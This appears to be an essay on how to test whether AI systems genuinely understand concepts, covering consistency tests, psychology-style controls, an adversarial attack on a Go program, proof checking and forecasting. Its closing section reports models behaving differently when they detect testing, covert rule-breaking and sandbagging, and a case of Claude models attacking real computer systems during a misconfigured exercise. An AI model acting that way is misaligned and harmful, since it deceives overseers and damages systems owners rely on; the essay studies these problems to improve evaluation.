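Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers were consistent. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result was an example. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time, and those of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 about 2%. The researchers conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent as well as mistaken. That seems fair for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1's answers were almost always consistent, and it still had the joint-highest error rate on editing. A model whose answers are consistent but differ from the graders' judgements may have a slightly different concept, or may just be bad at editing.

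In a more general test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly. They gave each question a right answer or a deliberately wrong one, and graded that answer. About 31% of the grades did not match whether the answer was meant to be right or wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also approve a bad answer by mistake. But some of the mismatches could be slips, or "wrong" answers that happened to be right.

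These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published replication on models from 2026. The closest work is *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which uses a game where competing sellers choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but almost never carried one out. GPT-5-mini carried one out in up to 25.9% of cases. All the percentages are multiples of 1/27, so each probably represents only 27 attempts. A model that usually fails to describe the right strategy also hasn't passed a keystone.

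### Failures with another cause

A nervous student can fail a test despite having the ability it is supposed to measure. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that every failure shows a lack of competence.

An examiner can test a model's grammar by showing it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asking which is the better sentence. Hu and Frank (2024) compared this with a direct method, which checks the sentence to which the model assigned the higher probability. The direct method gave different and often better results. A model can evidently track agreement between subject and verb without being able to answer a question about it, so answering the question requires an additional skill.

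*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) calls the difference between the two scores the "inarticulate gap". In Gemma 3 models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, the gap in the languages with the most resources was 47 percentage points for the smallest model and 7 for the largest. The chatbot versions still had a gap. Asking is therefore a very poor way to test a small model's grammar, but a better way to test a large model's.

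Testing models and people under different conditions can also distort comparisons between them. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Lampinen later pointed out that only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

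A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe a recurrent-depth model, built by Geiping and colleagues, completing a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks" after a few repetitions of its layers and reversed that order after more, so an examiner who stopped it early would have recorded a failure of common sense.

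We could excuse any failure this way, so Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand actually lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. People can still disagree about whether it is separate, as they do about letter puzzles. One such puzzle uses an alphabet that begins a, b, e, d, c, f. If "abe" changes to "abd", then "edc" should change to "edf". Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT models did much worse with rearranged alphabets than with the usual one, while people did about equally well on both. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzle requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

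Printing a number beside each letter would be one way to test the reply. If the models then solved the puzzles, counting was probably the obstacle. The potemkin results need similar checks. A language model receives text in pieces that don't mark syllables, so it could know what a haiku is and still miscount. But miscounting syllables can't explain mistakes about game theory.

### Generality without human categories

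The opposite mistake is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a method because it is unfamiliar. Millière and Rathkopf would instead judge a method by how general and flexible it is. To measure generality, an examiner has to present new cases, and must first decide which cases count as new and which are relevantly similar to the old ones. The examiner may rely on human categories to make those decisions.

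In some subjects, what counts as correct doesn't depend on how a system organises its knowledge. Anyone can check an addition program on longer numbers, because arithmetic determines the right answers whatever method the program uses. The tests with taxi routes work in a similar way, because the street map determines which routes lead to the same corner.

For less orderly subjects, researchers disagree about how useful human tests are. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should stop giving AI systems human tests and develop AI-specific ones. By contrast, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes what systems can do in relation to human cognitive abilities. Millière and Rathkopf think we can start by looking for human abilities if we are ready to revise the list as we learn how the system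 works. This seems the most practical approach, since examiners need some idea of what to look for when they start.

Researchers can also try to identify abilities from patterns in test scores. If models that do well on test A also do well on test B, but often do badly on test C, A and B may depend on one ability and C on another. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding these patterns. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis that found a single factor behind 72% of the variation shared by the tests on one leaderboard, and another that found eight factors across 44 benchmarks. The number of abilities found evidently depends on the tests, the models and the method, and people still write all the questions.

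Mistakes may be more informative. Exams work for people because teachers know the usual misunderstandings, so a list of machine misunderstandings might let us write keystones for machines. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) studies networks that learn the results of actions in small artificial worlds. When a network got an unfamiliar action wrong, it often gave the result of a different action from the same starting point. This accounted for 64% of the errors of networks trained to predict the next state. An examiner who knew this could choose cases in which the two actions have different results, so that confusing them would not produce the right answer by luck.

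### Lessons from a horse and some infants

Psychologists have long studied the minds of animals and babies without being able to ask them questions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, proposes using psychologists' methods to evaluate machines in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a NeurIPS 2025 lecture. The talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* makes a similar suggestion and adds methods for studying people with brain injuries.

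Clever Hans was a German horse who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He could apparently do arithmetic and read a clock, even when his trainer was absent, and a 1904 investigation judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed slightly. More arithmetic questions would not have revealed this, because Hans would have kept getting them right. To discover it, Pfungst had to think of another way Hans could be getting the right answers and then prevent him from using it.

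Mitchell also describes a debate about whether babies prefer those who help others. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill while one puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. The babies usually reached for the helper. In 2012 other researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they made it bounce only after being pushed down, babies usually chose the puppet that had pushed it down, and when it bounced in both scenes, they chose each puppet equally often. The original team disputed this, but in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell argues that AI researchers rarely test one another's findings this many times.

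In her own group's work, people and three AI models solved puzzles in which they had to find and state the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules referred to the numbers that encoded the colours, such as 8 for light blue.

It would be chauvinistic to mark such a rule wrong just because the puzzle's designer intended a different one. But we can test how general the rule is by changing the numbers that stand for colours. If light blue becomes 1 instead of 8, a rule about horizontal and vertical shapes still works, while a rule that looks for the largest number may fail. The stated rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, but Mitchell regards them as only a first approximation to the mechanism. This caution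 is justified because a model can describe carrying the one when it added by another method.

Experiments from psychology can also go wrong when researchers use them on machines. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model is more willing to grant a burdensome request after receiving a favour. With or without the favour, a model playing an agreeable character complied 100% of the time and one playing a disagreeable character almost never did. The character description had determined the result, so the favour could not change it. The paper also warns that repeated answers from one model, unlike answers from 100 different people, are not a sample from a population.

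### Strong players with a blind spot

A long record of success can hide a serious gap. Go programs have been stronger than the best human players for years. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat one of these programs. The opponent usually won, although it lost to human amateurs. Its best-known strategy was to get the program to surround a group of stones with a ring of its own, and then capture the ring. The program seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late. People learned the strategy and used it to beat the program too. Later defences made the known attacks less effective, but new attackers still found ways to win.

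A Go player would say that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group. What the program had learned about capture matched the players' concept in the positions that strong players usually reach, but differed from it in a kind of position they rarely create. An observer would naturally have assumed the program had the same concept, because it had handled capture well in so many ordinary games.

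The defeats don't show that the program knew nothing about capture. Wang and colleagues could train their opponent over many games against a target that didn't learn from its losses. Nobody can do this with a human champion, so people might have similar blind spots that no one has been able to find.

This kind of search is still one of the better ways to test generality without assuming human categories. The attacker needs no theory of how the program works, because the rules of Go decide who wins. The search works much less well where running many trials is impractical or where nobody can tell whether an attack has succeeded.

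### Knowing that a result holds

If we mainly want to rely on a system's results, we can check those directly and ignore how it reached them. Mathematics allows the strictest check, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify a formal proof even if a machine produced it by a method no one understands.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Lean would accept a proof of "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square", which is true because there are no such primes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of them formally verified. Mathematicians would have to read the rest to know whether they are right. One mathematician spending a week on each of the 722 would need almost 14 years.

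A verified proof can also leave people without an explanation. For example, *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. We can prove this by checking the numbers from 0 to 5, which give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120. These cases are enough because adding 6 to *n* doesn't change the remainder when *n*³ − *n* is divided by 6. The proof is complete, but it makes the result look like a coincidence. Another proof shows why the result holds by rewriting the expression as (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1), the product of three consecutive numbers. One of them is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, so the product is divisible by 6.

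The second proof also suggests new results, such as that the product of four consecutive numbers is always divisible by 24. Someone who had only checked six cases would have no reason to expect this. We can therefore test for understanding by asking the machine, or the people who read its proof, to extend a result. A machine might be able to extend a result that its readers can only verify.

Experiments can check results outside mathematics. Suppose a model recommends 50 proteins that might break down a plastic. When researchers test them, 12 work, compared with one of 50 chosen at random. The model has evidently learned something useful, whether or not anyone can say what.

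Researchers can test forecasts by waiting for the outcomes and calculating a Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A system that gives 90% to each of ten events, nine of which happen, scores 0.09, while always answering 50% would score 0.25.

A good record on experiments or forecasts covers only the conditions in which people collected it. The network trained on orbits predicted positions almost perfectly but was no guide to forces, and the Go program had an excellent record before Wang and colleagues attacked it. A proof covers every case in its statement, but it is little evidence that the system's next unverified proof will be correct.

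### Safety tests and their human labels

Safety researchers rarely have anything like a proof checker. They have to decide beforehand what dangerous behaviour would look like. Pierucci and colleagues point out that safety researchers do this in human terms, such as deception, power seeking, self-preservation and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). For each, researchers create situations that might bring it out and choose signs to look for.

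The word "deceptive" may describe what an agent does without identifying what leads the agent to do it. Suppose an agent tends to delete records when its task is nearly finished, a tool has just failed, and nobody will check its work until the next day. A team testing for deception writes 200 scenarios in which the agent could benefit from lying. If each of the three conditions has an independent 10% chance of holding in any given scenario, there is about an 82% chance that no scenario has all three. The agent could pass the test and still delete records once deployed. People could easily describe this combination if they knew about it, but it would be even harder to deliberately test for a distinction they can't describe.

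A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, so a good result may partly be an effect of the test. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use better than chance, though not as well as people. In another study they cite, removing a model's written reasoning about being tested could increase its covert rule-breaking.

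In 2026, Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. If it attacked because it believed the targets weren't real, making it clearer that they were real should have stopped it, but this didn't work reliably. Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues don't regard the case as evidence of a xeno-representation, but it shows that a plausible explanation in human terms can predict behaviour poorly.

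Pierucci and colleagues nevertheless consider the familiar categories indispensable for evaluation and governance. One good reason is that people would be the ones harmed. The break-ins mattered to the systems' owners whatever internal state produced them, and a test that catches such behaviour is useful even if its label is a poor guide to the cause. Testers can rely less on labels by recording concrete outcomes, such as deleted files and connections to outside systems, and by varying conditions at random instead of choosing only those that seem relevant to deception. Pierucci and colleagues would also search the model for internal states that predict harmful actions, including states nobody can yet name.
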